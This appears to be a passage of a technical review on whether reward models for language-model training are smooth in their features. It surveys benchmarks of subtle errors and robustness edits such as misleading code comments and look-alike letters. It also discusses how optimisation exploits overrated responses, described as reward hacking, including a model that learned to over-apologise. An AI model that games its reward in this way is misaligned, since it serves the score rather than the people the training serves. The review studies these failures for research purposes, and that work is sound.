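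*Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compares the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a close paraphrase and with its negation. In eight of nine embedding models, the negation was closer to the original sentence than the paraphrase was, and in the ninth the two tied. In one model, the similarity was 0.82 for the paraphrase and 0.94 for the negation, which correspond to distances of 0.60 and 0.35.

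If the reward gap between the sentence and its negation is 3, these distances require an $L$ of at least 8.7. Even at 8.7, the guarantee is very weak, because it allows the paraphrase's reward to differ from the original's by up to 5.2. A margin of 1.5 would guarantee the same preference only for responses whose distances from the sampled pair sum to less than 0.17, which excludes the paraphrase.

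Cao repeated the comparison on a dataset of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. For pairs rated roughly equivalent, the first sentence was closer to its own negation than to the second sentence in about 52% of cases. Even for the pairs rated most similar, the first sentence was closer to the second than to its negation in only 77% of cases.

A single word can have less effect on similarity in a longer sentence. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example of 40-odd words in which adding the harmless words "very well" results in a similarity of 0.96, and negating one of the two sentences results in 0.98.

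The models often do encode negation, but it contributes little to the distance. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) examined the text encoder of a model that matches text to images. Putting "not" before a concept moved its vector by 31% of the vector's length, in a fairly consistent direction across concepts. Cao improved the models' handling of negation without retraining them, by giving more weight to the coordinates that best distinguish negations from paraphrases. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) reports large improvements after fine-tuning an encoder on artificial examples.

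These models aren't reward models, and their developers trained them largely to recognise shared topics. A reward model's last hidden state may separate a statement from its negation better, particularly after training on comparisons.

### Reward models and subtle errors

Xie and colleagues measured the distance between the last hidden states of chosen and rejected responses in RewardBench, a benchmark of such pairs. Pairs in the reasoning category, which includes the Go programs, were closest together. Safety and chat pairs were much further apart. A typical safety pair contrasts a refusal with an answer to a harmful request, so the large distance doesn't show what happens when one added line breaks a rule.

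Close pairs are also harder to learn from. Let $h^+$ and $h^-$ be the last hidden states of the chosen and rejected responses, and $d$ the current difference between their scores. If training changes only the linear head, a step of size $\eta$ on this pair changes the difference by

$$\eta\,(1 - \sigma(d))\,\lVert h^+ - h^- \rVert^2.$$

The model therefore learns to rank a pair ten times closer together a hundred times more slowly from that pair's own label. Xie and colleagues' method, NormBT, compensates by giving close pairs more weight in the loss. Over five random seeds, it raised average accuracy on reasoning pairs from 65.3% to 70.5%. So the original features, or those that training could produce from them, must have contained usable information about some errors that standard training missed. But close pairs can be near-duplicates with noisy labels, and Xie and colleagues warn that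 NormBT may amplify that noise.

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether reward models are sensitive to subtle errors. In one example, a correct response explains that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and a wrong one replaces "superposition" with "entanglement". A reward model scored them 4.48 and 4.47, which corresponds to a barely over 50% probability of preferring the correct response. A longer version of the wrong response scored 4.66.

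The best of nearly 40 reward models averaged 70.1% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. It scored 95.7% on safety, 69.5% on chat, 60.6% on mathematics and 54.5% on code. When the wrong response had the more attractive style, its accuracy fell to 46.6%. These scores date from 2024, and newer models may do better, but researchers still use the benchmark, for example in *RightDiff* (2026). Xie and colleagues' small reward models stayed at about 50% on the benchmark's code questions, with or without NormBT.

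Only some RM-Bench pairs are minimal edits. Liu and colleagues inserted errors into the chat responses, but for mathematics and code they sampled several answers and paired a correct one with an incorrect one. Inserted errors may also be unusually easy to detect. *RewardBench 2* (2025) compared factual errors that language models made naturally with errors they were told to make, and reward models were less accurate on the natural ones.

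Formal mathematics provides a cleaner test, because a program can verify every label. *FormalRewardBench* (Ulusan, Akbudak et al., 2026) pairs correct proofs in the proof language Lean with copies that fail Lean's checker because of a single change, such as swapping one hypothesis for another. Language models had to pick the correct proof from each pair, and an answer counted only if it was right with the proofs shown in both orders. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with 46%, where independent coin flips would give 25%.

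CompassJudger-14B, a model trained to judge responses, scored 28% on these edits but 100% when Python code replaced the Lean proof. Similarity isn't the only source of difficulty, though, because the same judge scored 2% on long, elaborate wrong proofs, which the language model had written from scratch. These tests also used language models that read both proofs, not reward models that score a feature vector.

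A model may score poorly on subtle errors because its training data contained too few of them, so poor scores don't prove that the true reward is steep in the model's features. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that if every rejected response is obviously bad, the comparisons may teach a model about format or refusals but not about subtle truthfulness.

### When two responses share a vector

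In the limiting case, two responses of different worth have the same feature vector. Suppose the feature map only counts words. "The drug is safe, not dangerous" and "The drug is dangerous, not safe" contain the same words, so $\phi(a) = \phi(b)$. For any function $f$ whatsoever,

$$f(\phi(a)) = f(\phi(b)).$$

A reward model that uses these features must give both sentences the same score, so it predicts a preference probability of 0.5. Its average loss on this pair is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. If 95% of annotators prefer one sentence, a model that could score the two differently could reach a loss of about 0.20. Closing this gap requires a different feature map, because more labels or a larger head would still leave the two scores equal.

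A language model's hidden state depends on word order, so it avoids this collision, but others are unavoidable. A vector of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each can take at most $2^{65{,}536}$ values. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more than that many strings of 4,380 tokens, so some strings must share a vector. Most of these strings are gibberish, and near-collisions are probably the more common problem for sensible responses.

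A real title and a fake one produce different feature vectors because their texts differ. But if the language model has no information about whether a paper exists, real and fake references may be thoroughly mixed in feature space. A steep enough function could still score every labelled reference correctly, but it wouldn't reliably score new ones.

### Moving the burden to the feature map

One response to these cases is to choose features in which the reward is smooth. Rearranging the Lipschitz condition shows what this requires:

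$$\lVert \phi(a) - \phi(b) \rVert \ge \frac{|r^*(a) - r^*(b)|}{L}.$$

The feature map must separate any two responses at least in proportion to how differently people value them, including responses that nobody has compared. It must therefore already encode much of what people value.

A good choice of features can greatly reduce the number of comparisons needed. Suppose nine coordinates between 0 and 1 describe topic and style, and the reward changes by at most 1 per unit of distance across them. A tenth coordinate, for negation, ranges only from 0 to 0.1, but the reward changes steadily by 3 across that range. If we measure distance by the largest coordinate difference, $L$ can be as high as 31, and learning the reward to within 0.1 takes about $8 \times 10^{20}$ balls. Stretching the negation coordinate by a factor of 30 reduces $L$ to at most 2 and the number of balls to $3 \times 10^{10}$,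 which is still too many. To do this, we need to know which coordinate to stretch and by how much. Cao learned both from examples of negation.

Before any training on comparisons, one language model's features on their own encoded people's preferences only weakly. Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, trained small classifiers on the hidden states of a frozen model with 2.6 billion parameters. A linear classifier correctly identified the preferred response 61.5% of the time, and a small neural network that scored each response separately did so 64.9% of the time. Disagreement among annotators also limits such scores, and a larger model might do better.

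Training the feature map along with the head can separate right answers from wrong ones, but the model must then learn from the comparisons which distinctions matter. Smoothness was supposed to reduce the number of labels needed, and if it holds only in learned features, the labels used to learn them count towards that number.

### Smoothness between jumps and for most pairs

A weaker assumption is that the reward is smooth within regions and jumps only at their boundaries. A sampled preference then carries over to a pair of unseen responses if each is in the same region as its sampled neighbour. In the earlier cover of the unit cube by balls of radius 0.1, a flat boundary parallel to one face crosses only one of the five layers of balls, which is a fifth of the balls in any number of dimensions. The Lipschitz argument still works in the other four fifths.

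This fits cases with few boundaries, such as the one between refusing a request and answering it. If no sensible response falls between the two, the reward may be Lipschitz on the responses that exist. For example, a jump of 3 in reward across an empty gap of 1.5 in feature space gives $L = 2$.

Factual accuracy can involve far more boundaries. A response with 20 independent claims has about a million possible combinations of true and false, and each could be a separate region. If boundaries cross most of the balls, piecewise smoothness helps little. Smaller balls would reduce the share that a boundary crosses, but dividing their radius by ten in ten dimensions takes $10^{10}$ times as many balls.

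We could instead require smoothness for most pairs. For two responses drawn from a chosen distribution, the condition becomes

$$P\big(|r^*(z) - r^*(z')| > L\lVert z - z' \rVert\big) \le \eta,$$

where $\eta$ is the tolerated share of exceptions. This is much more plausible, since two independently written responses rarely differ by a single word. It could support an average guarantee on responses from the same distribution.

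Selection can make the exceptions much more important, as it can with a reward model's rare large errors. If 1% of candidate responses are wrong but resemble a good labelled response, and candidates are independent, a best-of-100 sample contains at least one of them 63% of the time. A reward model that relies on similarity will tend to overrate such candidates. Reinforcement learning can also make them more common, raising the rate above 1%.

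### Averaging over annotators

The average of many annotators' preferences can be smooth even when each annotator's preference changes abruptly. Suppose one feature measures how rude a joke is, from 0 to 1, and each annotator accepts jokes up to a personal limit and rejects ruder ones. If these limits are spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.8, the share of annotators who accept a joke falls steadily from 1 to 0 over that range, at about 1.7 per unit of rudeness.

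Averaging across people smooths out jumps in their preferences only if those jumps occur in different places. Nearly everyone who checks the multiplication will reject 418, so averaging leaves that jump intact. Averaging therefore supports the smoothness assumption better for matters of taste than for errors of fact.

Averaging also discards information about individuals. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) describes a question on which 51% of users prefer one response and 49% the other. Always giving the majority's choice disappoints 49% of users, and choosing at random in the same proportions disappoints every user about half the time. The average reward difference between the two responses might be close to zero, and so compatible with a small $L$, even if every user has a strong preference.

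### Features that depend on the situation

A reward can look abrupt because the features omit something relevant. For a robot in a kitchen, distance from the stove hardly matters unless the stove is hot. If distance is the only feature, a safe situation and a dangerous one can have the same feature value.

Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, address this with calibrated features. A calibrated feature takes the original feature and the robot's full situation $s$, and returns a new value between 0 and 1:

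$$\phi_i'(\phi_i(s), s).$$

When the stove is cold, every distance from it should produce the same value. To learn this function, the method has a person compare two situations and say in which one the robot better respects a single feature, such as staying away from the stove, or that the two are equal. Ordinary preference comparisons then determine how much each calibrated feature counts towards the reward.

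Forsey-Smerek and colleagues tested the method in three simulated environments, in which a robot arm carried a block, a cup or a utensil. A situation consisted of 23 numbers, two of which changed the importance of other features, for example the stove's heat and the cup's fullness. The comparison methods learned a shared representation from up to 50 training tasks. The researchers report that calibrated features reached the same accuracy with a tenth as many preference queries, and performed up to 15% better when only 5 to 10 queries were available. In a separate study, 12 people taught the system their own contextual preferences.

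These results show that adding the situation to a feature can make a reward much easier to learn, but not that human rewards are smooth. In the simulations, the true reward was a weighted sum of calibrated features, so it was Lipschitz in those features by construction. Heat and distance are also continuous physical quantities, and it is less clear what the equivalent would be for a wrong digit.

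### Features that different people weigh differently

A shared reward also cannot represent two people who value the same response differently. Barreto and colleagues give each user $h$ a personal set of weights on shared features:

$$r_h(x,y) = \phi(x,y)^\top w_h.$$

They learn the features from many raters' comparisons, each labelled with its rater. For a new user, they freeze the features and estimate only $w_h$, which takes few examples. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) similarly separates learning what each moral value means in a setting from learning how much each agent cares about it.

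Barreto and colleagues bound the difference between a fixed model's loss on the training data and its expected loss over all users. With a fixed number of raters, the bound never reaches zero, however many comparisons each rater makes. For example, if the loss has a variance of 0.02 within raters and 0.02 between them, 10,000 comparisons give a bound of about 0.006 at 95% confidence when each comes from a different rater, but about 0.053 when 100 raters make 100 each. In experiments with language models, their method's advantage over a single shared reward grew with the number of raters and with how much the raters disagreed.

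Each personal reward is linear in the features, so its Lipschitz constant is at most the length of its weight vector $w_h$. The average reward is also linear, and its weight vector is no longer than the personal ones are on average. If half the users have weights $w$ and the other half $-w$, the average reward is zero everywhere, which makes it perfectly smooth but useless to all of them.

Smoothness is an assumption of this model, not a finding about people. Personal weights also can't make up for a poor feature map. If $\phi$ assigns the same vector to the correct Go program and the broken one, both programs get the same reward under any user's weights.

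## How do reward models depart from smoothness, and what does that do to training?

A reward model is too steep where its score changes but the quality of the response does not, and too flat where the quality changes but the score barely does. Steepness allows large errors on responses missing from the preference data, and training then makes the overrated ones more common. Flatness slows training, even if the reward model ranks every response correctly.

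One reward model can have both faults. Suppose a feature vector has one coordinate for accuracy and one for length, each between 0 and 1, and the true reward is twice the accuracy. A reward model that gives accuracy a weight of 0.5 and length a weight of 2 is too flat in accuracy and too steep in length. It scores a long, wrong response 2 and a short, correct one 0.5. Yet its Lipschitz constant is 2.06, almost the same as the true reward's 2, so comparing the two constants wouldn't reveal either fault.

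The near-tie between "superposition" and "entanglement" in RM-Bench was an example of flatness. Testing for steepness requires the opposite kind of edit, which changes the text without changing its quality.

### Edits that shouldn't matter

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applies 28 such edits to the response pairs in RewardBench. Nine use fixed templates, such as putting quotation marks around the text or writing the question in a simple letter-shift cipher. Ten imitate everyday noise, including paraphrases, typos, translation into Spanish and back, and letters from other alphabets that look identical. The other nine are for particular subjects. For example, one shortens the variable names in a program, and another swaps the answer formats of the right and wrong solutions to a mathematics problem.

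The team tested ten models that ranked near the top of RewardBench in December 2024. Seven output a score and have between 3 and 27 billion parameters. The other three are language models with 8 or 70 billion parameters that read both responses and pick one. The measure is how often a model still ranks the better response first, where guessing would give 50%. Two of the scoring models give an idea of the range:

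| Edit | Skywork, 8 billion parameters | InternLM2, 20 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation marks | 91% → 92% | 92% → 91% |
| Paraphrase | 91% → 75% | 88% → 80% |
| Question in cipher | 91% → 66% | 92% → 68% |
| Look-alike letters | 90% → 59% | 88% → 53% |
| Swapped answer formats | 95% → 73% | 94% → 95% |
| Misleading code comments | 93% → 22% | 96% → 56% |

Swapping in look-alike letters is the fairest test of these edits, because a human reader sees no difference. The misleading comments label each line of the correct program "bad" and each line of the wrong one "good". They don't change how the programs work, but a person might reasonably mark a program down for false comments. A language model wrote the paraphrases, and some may have changed the meaning slightly.

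Ranking accuracy is also an indirect measure of steepness. An edit that raises both responses' scores by 2 changes the scores a lot but doesn't change their ranking. If the original margin was only 0.01, a tiny shift can reverse the ranking. Wu and colleagues found that some edits changed the scores drastically but had little effect on accuracy. They also expect inputs tailored to a particular model to cause larger drops in accuracy.

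Steepness also affects models that judge images. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tests models that judge whether a robot has carried out an instruction, rewording the instruction while keeping the robot's behaviour the same. When the wording changed between describing the action and describing the goal, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama 4 Scout switched between "failure" and "success" on more than half of the recordings. Dedicated reward models were much more stable. Even a uniform score shift matters here, because the model judges success or failure on an absolute scale.

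### Training on paraphrases

Wu and colleagues also tried to reduce the fault. They trained a reward model on responses with human ratings $s$, and had a language model write a paraphrase $\tilde y$ of each response $y$. The loss for one response is

$$\big(r_\theta(x,y)-s\big)^2 + \alpha\big(r_\theta(x,y)-r_\theta(x,\tilde y)\big)^2.$$

The first term rewards accuracy, and the second penalises any difference between the scores of a response and its paraphrase. With $\alpha = 10$, the value they used, a difference of 0.5 adds 2.5 to the loss. The table shows accuracy on the original pairs and on the edited ones:

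| Category | Standard training | Paraphrase training | Drop, standard | Drop, paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 90.5% → 82.6% | 15.3 | 7.9 |
| Hard chat | 70.6% → 54.1% | 66.4% → 57.7% | 16.6 | 8.7 |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 78.9% → 73.1% | 9.2 | 5.8 |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% | 84.9% → 69.1% | 20.7 | 15.8 |

The drop in accuracy after editing shrinks in every category, but partly because accuracy on the original pairs is lower. For hard chat it shrinks by about 8 points, with 4.2 from lower accuracy on the original pairs and 3.6 from higher accuracy on the edited ones. In the safety category, the paraphrase-trained model is less accurate on both. Wu and colleagues consider the edited pairs the better guide to quality, because models may have overfitted to the original benchmark. Another possible explanation for the lower original accuracy is that the paraphrase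 penalty also reduced some score differences that matter, since a model can avoid the penalty entirely by giving every response the same score.

The benefit extends to edits that the model never trained on. It is less consistent for paraphrases. The drop caused by paraphrasing shrank from 5.0 to 1.4 points for chat, but hardly changed for hard chat and grew slightly for reasoning. Adding the paraphrases as extra rated examples without the penalty helped less overall.

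Wu and colleagues then used both reward models for best-of-64 selection and for fine-tuning a language model on the selected responses. The paraphrase-trained reward model led to better outputs in up to 59% of comparisons. Llama-3-70B, which also wrote the paraphrases, judged the outputs, so human judges might have found a different advantage. In small samples of responses with nearly equal length, the win rates were 58% and 57% for selection and 52% for fine-tuning. With at most 250 comparisons, 52% isn't clearly different from a tie.

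### Is the feature map or the head at fault?

An edit changes the text, so a large change in score can have two causes. With a linear head,

$$r_\theta(\text{edited}) - r_\theta(\text{original}) = w^\top\big(\phi(\text{edited}) - \phi(\text{original})\big).$$

The feature map may have moved the vector a long way, or it may have moved the vector a short way in a direction that the head weights heavily. If the movement is large, a smoother head can help only by responding less to it, which may also hide real differences. If the movement is small but heavily weighted, changing $w$ may be enough.

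Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, separated the two by freezing the feature map and changing only the head. Their benchmark has 1,203 pairs of a good response and a flawed one, covering 13 kinds of flaw. For the legal and policy questions, two attorneys wrote or revised the good responses, and a language model rewrote each to add one flaw while keeping the length almost the same. The eight reward models they tested scored the good response higher in 68% to 84% of pairs overall, but did much worse on some flaws. When the flawed response left out appropriate caveats, one model scored the good response higher only 21% of the time.

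HARVE edits the head in three steps:

1. For each of the three or four kinds of flaw that a model handles worst, it collects training pairs in which the flawed response has the higher score.
2. It subtracts the good response's last hidden state from the flawed one's and averages the results, which gives one direction per kind of flaw.
3. It removes the part of $w$ that lies along these directions, multiplied by a strength $\alpha$.

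If $w = (1, 2)$ and the flaw direction is $(0, 1)$, a strength of 1 gives the new head $(1, 0)$, which no longer responds to the flaw. A strength of 1.25 gives $(1, -0.5)$, which penalises it.

Liu and colleagues report an average gain of 21.1 percentage points on the targeted flaws, with individual models gaining between 15 and 36. The features therefore already contained usable information about these flaws, but the original heads used it badly. The best strength was above 1 for every model, so the most effective heads penalised a direction that the original ones had rewarded. The directions could partly reflect the style of the language model that rewrote the responses, but seven of the eight models also improved on the hard version of RM-Bench, which uses other pairs. However, the edit lowered one model's accuracy on RM-Bench's mathematics questions from 36% to 29%, probably because the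 removed directions also carried information useful for those questions.

These pairs differ in quality, so the result doesn't explain why scores change when only the wording changes. When letters are replaced with look-alikes, the feature map is the more likely cause, because unfamiliar characters make the language model split words into different tokens.

### How errors grow between compared responses

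Steepness matters for generalisation because, even when a reward model is accurate at a compared response, it limits how far from that response we can trust the model's scores. Suppose the reward model has Lipschitz constant $M$ and the true reward has constant $L$ in the same features. Comparisons don't determine the offset of the scores for each prompt, so we first shift the model's scores on each prompt to match the true rewards as closely as possible.

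Take a compared response with feature vector $z_i$ and an unseen one with feature vector $z$. Between them the model's score changes by at most $M\lVert z - z_i\rVert$ and the true reward by at most $L\lVert z - z_i\rVert$. In the worst case they move in opposite directions, and both changes add to the error that was already there:

$$|r_\theta(z) - r^*(z)| \;\le\; |r_\theta(z_i) - r^*(z_i)| + (M + L)\lVert z - z_i\rVert.$$

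If the error at the compared response is 0.1, the constants are $M = 3$ and $L = 1$, and the distance is 0.5, the error can reach $0.1 + 4 \times 0.5 = 2.1$. For example, the compared response might have a true reward of 1.0 and a score of 1.1. At the unseen response, the score could rise from 1.1 to 2.6 while the true reward falls from 1.0 to 0.5. The model would then predict that 89% of people prefer the unseen response to another with an accurate score of 0.5, although people like the two equally.

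Reducing $M$ from 3 to 1 lowers the limit to 1.1, but reducing it below $L$ may leave the model unable to fit the comparisons. For example, suppose two compared responses are 2 apart and their true rewards differ by 2. A model with $M = 0.5$ can give them scores at most 1 apart, so at least one score is off by 0.5 or more.

The error can change more slowly than the bound allows. In the example with accuracy and length, $M + L$ is 4.06, but the error changes by at most 2.5 per unit of distance, and in some directions it doesn't change at all. The bound also assumes that the true reward is Lipschitz, so it fails where a wrong digit makes the true reward jump.

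### Why optimisation finds overrated responses

For a randomly chosen response, a reward model's errors may cancel on average, but selection by score favours the overrated ones.

Suppose a language model writes 100 candidate responses. Ninety are close to compared responses and have a true reward of 0, and their scores have random errors of about 0.1. The other ten are far from any compared response and have a true reward of −1, and their scores have random errors of about 2. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, one of the ten distant responses gets the highest score about 95% of the time. Best-of-100 selection therefore gives an average true reward of about −0.95, compared with −0.1 for a random pick.

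Reinforcement learning makes such responses more common. Under the objective with a Kullback-Leibler penalty, the best possible policy is proportional to

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r_\theta(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

An overestimate of 2.1 therefore multiplies a response's probability by $e^{2.1/\beta}$ compared with an equally good response with an accurate score. For $\beta = 0.5$, the factor is about 67.

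*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that a good fit to the comparisons doesn't guarantee accuracy on the optimised language model's responses. The reward model's errors help determine those responses.

### What the Kullback-Leibler penalty leaves open

The penalty depends only on the probabilities of responses, not on where they lie in feature space. Suppose two responses each have a starting probability of one in a million. Raising either to one in ten, with all the others scaled down in proportion, gives a divergence of about 1.06, so the penalty is the same for both. But if one response is 0.1 from the nearest compared response and the other is 5 away, the earlier constants allow errors of 0.5 and 20.1 respectively.

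The Kullback-Leibler divergence can also be large for a harmless change. *Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Na, Na and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that describes a picture of a small cat. The starting model puts most of its probability on "cat", one new policy on "kitten" and another on "table". The divergence is infinite for both new policies, because each uses words that have no probability under the starting model. Other common divergences are finite but still the same for both policies. Na and colleagues propose a penalty that accounts for distances between tokens, though not between whole responses, and report better results than with the standard penalty.

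### Does overoptimisation happen far from the data?

In overoptimisation, which many researchers call reward hacking, the score and the true reward typically rise together at first, and then the true reward falls while the score keeps rising. Gao, Schulman and Hilton described this pattern in 2022. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that they found the gap between score and true reward grows predictably with the strength of optimisation. It also reports that Direct Preference Optimization, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, shows similar declines, sometimes before finishing one pass through the data.

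Recent training runs follow the same pattern. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained a language model on medical questions, with rewards based on rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good response. It also tracked a separate measure of quality on a harder medical benchmark. This measure peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and was lower by step 600, while the rubric score rose to 72%. Quality fell most on questions unlike those in training, dropping 22 points from its peak on science questions. Overoptimisation therefore doesn't require a learned linear head.

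It is harder to establish whether overrated responses lie far away in feature space. The best evidence that they do comes from *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025). Its reward model, InfoRM, compresses responses into features that keep information predicting preferences and discard much of the rest. GPT-4 identified responses with typical signs of overoptimisation, such as excessive caution or repetition. Across four language models and 15 datasets, these responses were much further from the starting model's responses in this feature space than normal ones were. The share of outliers stayed low early in reinforcement learning and then rose sharply.

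The result depends on how one measures distance. Miao and colleagues used the Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to steps in directions where ordinary responses vary little. If ordinary responses vary by 0.1 in one direction and by 1 in another, a step of 1 counts ten times as much in the first. Euclidean and cosine distance didn't separate the two groups clearly, and in a standard reward model's features, outliers weren't a reliable sign of overoptimisation. They also measured distance from the initial language model's responses, while the error bound uses distance from the compared responses. The finding therefore supports a link between distance and overoptimisation in one specially trained feature space, but not in reward models generally.

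A case study in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) suggests another cause. A reward model learned during its own training to give high scores to apologies, and the language model then apologised too often. An error learned this way can affect responses close to the reward model's training data as well as distant ones. The hidden states of the over-apologetic responses differed clearly from those of normal ones, but these responses may resemble each other simply because they all contain apologies.

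Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, report the opposite relationship. They trained three versions of a language model, varying how close each had to stay to its starting point, then optimised each against a group of reward models. The most conservative version wrote responses closest to the average of the reward models' training data, yet it had the largest measured damage from overoptimisation, at 145.8 compared with 43.0 and 31.1 for the other two.

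This evidence is weak. Three versions would line up in this order by chance one time in six. The damage measure counts only moments when the normalised score exceeds the normalised true reward, but for most of the training the score was below the true reward. Closeness to the average of the data also doesn't imply closeness to any compared response. If the feature vectors lie on a ring, for example, their average is at the centre, far from all of them. Still, the result is compatible with the error bound, which allows large errors far from the data and doesn't rule out errors near it.

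### When scores are too close together

A flat reward function causes trouble even if it ranks responses correctly. If it gives nearly the same score to all the responses the language model is likely to write, reinforcement learning has almost no signal to learn from.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, make this precise with the reward variance, which is the variance of the scores when the language model writes responses to a prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two such responses, so the arbitrary offset doesn't affect it. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

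$$(\text{reward variance})^{-1/3}.$$

If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this lower limit on the time is ten times higher. The limit applies to both the reward model's score and the true reward.

Suppose a language model is equally likely to write three responses with true rewards 0, 0.5 and 1. A reward model that scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 ranks them perfectly, but its variance is 2,500 times smaller than that of the true reward, which makes the lower limit about 14 times longer. Multiplying every score by 50 would fix this example, but it wouldn't help a reward model that already uses most of its range to separate responses the language model almost never writes. The experiments therefore put all the reward models on a common scale first.

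In the main experiment, Razin and colleagues trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters and used a strong existing reward model as the true reward. They trained five imperfect reward models on different mixtures of data, and made a sixth by compressing the true reward's scores without changing their order. The sixth had perfect accuracy but a variance of 0.11. The others had variances between 0.31 and 0.63, and ranked the language model's own responses correctly 59% to 66% of the time. The true reward rose much more slowly with the sixth model than with the less accurate ones.

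After one pass through the prompts, the increase in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the language model's own responses. Only a few reward models were tested, and the team built one of them to be accurate and flat, so the negative correlation may not hold for others. A combination of variance and accuracy predicted the increase best, with a correlation of 0.94. Early in training, some imperfect reward models worked better than the true reward, whose variance was only 0.26. With longer training on an imperfect reward model, the true reward levelled off sooner and could fall.

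A limit on steepness also limits the reward variance. If a language model's responses to a prompt are at most $D$ apart in feature space and the reward model has Lipschitz constant $M$, their scores lie within a range of width $MD$. The variance is then at most $(MD)^2/4$, which is 0.04 for $M = 1$ and $D = 0.4$. Halving $M$ reduces the error bound, but it also divides the maximum variance by four. Scaling the scores up afterwards would restore the variance, but it would also restore the steepness.

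Best-of-$n$ selection depends only on ranking responses correctly, so flatness alone doesn't harm it. In reinforcement learning, the harm depends on which responses the language model writes, because a reward model may give clearly different scores to one language model's responses and nearly identical scores to another's. When Razin and colleagues paired several language models with four public reward models, the best reward model varied by language model.

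## How do training methods rely on smoothness or impose it?

Some training methods rely on smoothness by assuming that responses with similar feature vectors deserve similar treatment, so one label or penalty can cover a whole neighbourhood. These methods go wrong where a small change to a response matters a lot. Other methods try to impose smoothness by changing a model so that its scores vary more gradually, which can flatten differences that people care about.

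### Synthetic pairs from latent noise

Tao and colleagues propose LENS, a method that creates new preference pairs without writing any text. It works on feature vectors:

1. A frozen language model reads each prompt with its preferred response and with its rejected one. This gives two vectors of 4,096 numbers, $e^+$ and $e^-$.
2. A variational autoencoder learns to compress these vectors. Its encoder maps a vector to a normal distribution over a latent space of only 16 dimensions, and its decoder maps a point in that space back to 4,096 numbers. Its training loss favours accurate reconstruction, keeps the distributions near a standard normal one, and pushes those of preferred and rejected responses apart.
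3. LENS adds random noise to each response's latent point several times and keeps the most probable results.
4. The decoder turns these into synthetic feature vectors. A vector that started from a preferred response counts as preferred, and one that started from a rejected response counts as rejected.
5. A small neural network learns a reward from the original and synthetic pairs together, using the Bradley-Terry loss.

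No annotator judges the synthetic pairs, so their labels are correct only if the noise was too small to reverse the preference. The paper's formula also pairs every preferred vector with every rejected one, including vectors from different prompts. Comparisons within prompts don't determine which vector in a cross-prompt pair has the higher reward, so smoothness alone cannot justify the labels on those pairs.

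### When does the label survive?

Theorem 1 in the LENS paper gives a condition for pairs that come from the same original pair. With high probability, the synthetic vectors $\hat e^+$ and $\hat e^-$ satisfy

$$r(\hat e^+) - r(\hat e^-) \;\ge\; r(e^+) - r(e^-) - 2L_r\,(L_g t + \epsilon)^{\alpha}.$$

Here $r$ is the best possible reward network, with Hölder constant $L_r$ and exponent $\alpha \le 1$, and $L_g$ is the decoder's Lipschitz constant. The norm of the noise rarely exceeds $t$, and $\epsilon$ is the largest reconstruction error.

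The proof bounds the error in each vector separately. Noise of length $t$ moves the decoded vector by at most $L_g t$, and imperfect reconstruction adds at most $\epsilon$. The Hölder condition then bounds the resulting change in reward. In the worst case, the preferred item's reward falls and the other's rises. With $\alpha = 1$, this is the margin-transfer inequality with a random distance.

The noise has a variance of 0.01 in each of 16 dimensions, so the theorem's formula gives $t = 0.64$ at 95% confidence. For 1,000 pairs, Tao and colleagues report a mean squared reconstruction error of 0.83, which corresponds to a typical distance of about 0.91. They don't estimate $L_r$ or $L_g$. If both constants and the exponent were 1, the margin could shrink by $2 \times (0.64 + 0.91) = 3.1$. The average original margin was 2.86, so the theorem wouldn't guarantee the label even for an average pair.

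In practice most labels seem to remain correct. Tao and colleagues used a network trained on 100,000 pairs as a stand-in for the best possible one. By its scores, the average margin fell only from 2.86 to 2.64, and 93.9% of pairs kept their order. But both the theorem and this check concern a network's reward. If that reward doesn't reflect a wrong digit, a synthetic label can pass the check even though people would reject it.

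### Is smoothness the reason LENS works?

The experiments started from 1,000 pairs from each of two datasets: HH-RLHF, which contains human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, and TL;DR, which contains summaries of Reddit posts. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct supplied the features and wrote 16 responses to each test prompt. Each trained reward model picked one response, and a stronger existing reward model scored the pick. The table shows the average score without extra data and with eightfold augmentation:

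| Method | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| LENS | 1.43 → 2.20 | 0.78 → 1.48 |
| New text, full fine-tuning | 1.49 → 1.93 | 0.69 → 1.23 |
| New text, small network on frozen features | 1.43 → 1.73 | 0.78 → 1.11 |
| Noise added directly to features | 1.43 → 1.46 | 0.78 → 0.79 |
| Features sampled from a normal distribution | 1.43 → 0.94 | 0.78 → 0.43 |

For the two "new text" rows, a language model wrote more responses and a reward model trained on over 100,000 pairs labelled them. LENS scored higher without these extra labels, and generated its data in 0.2 hours instead of 3.6.

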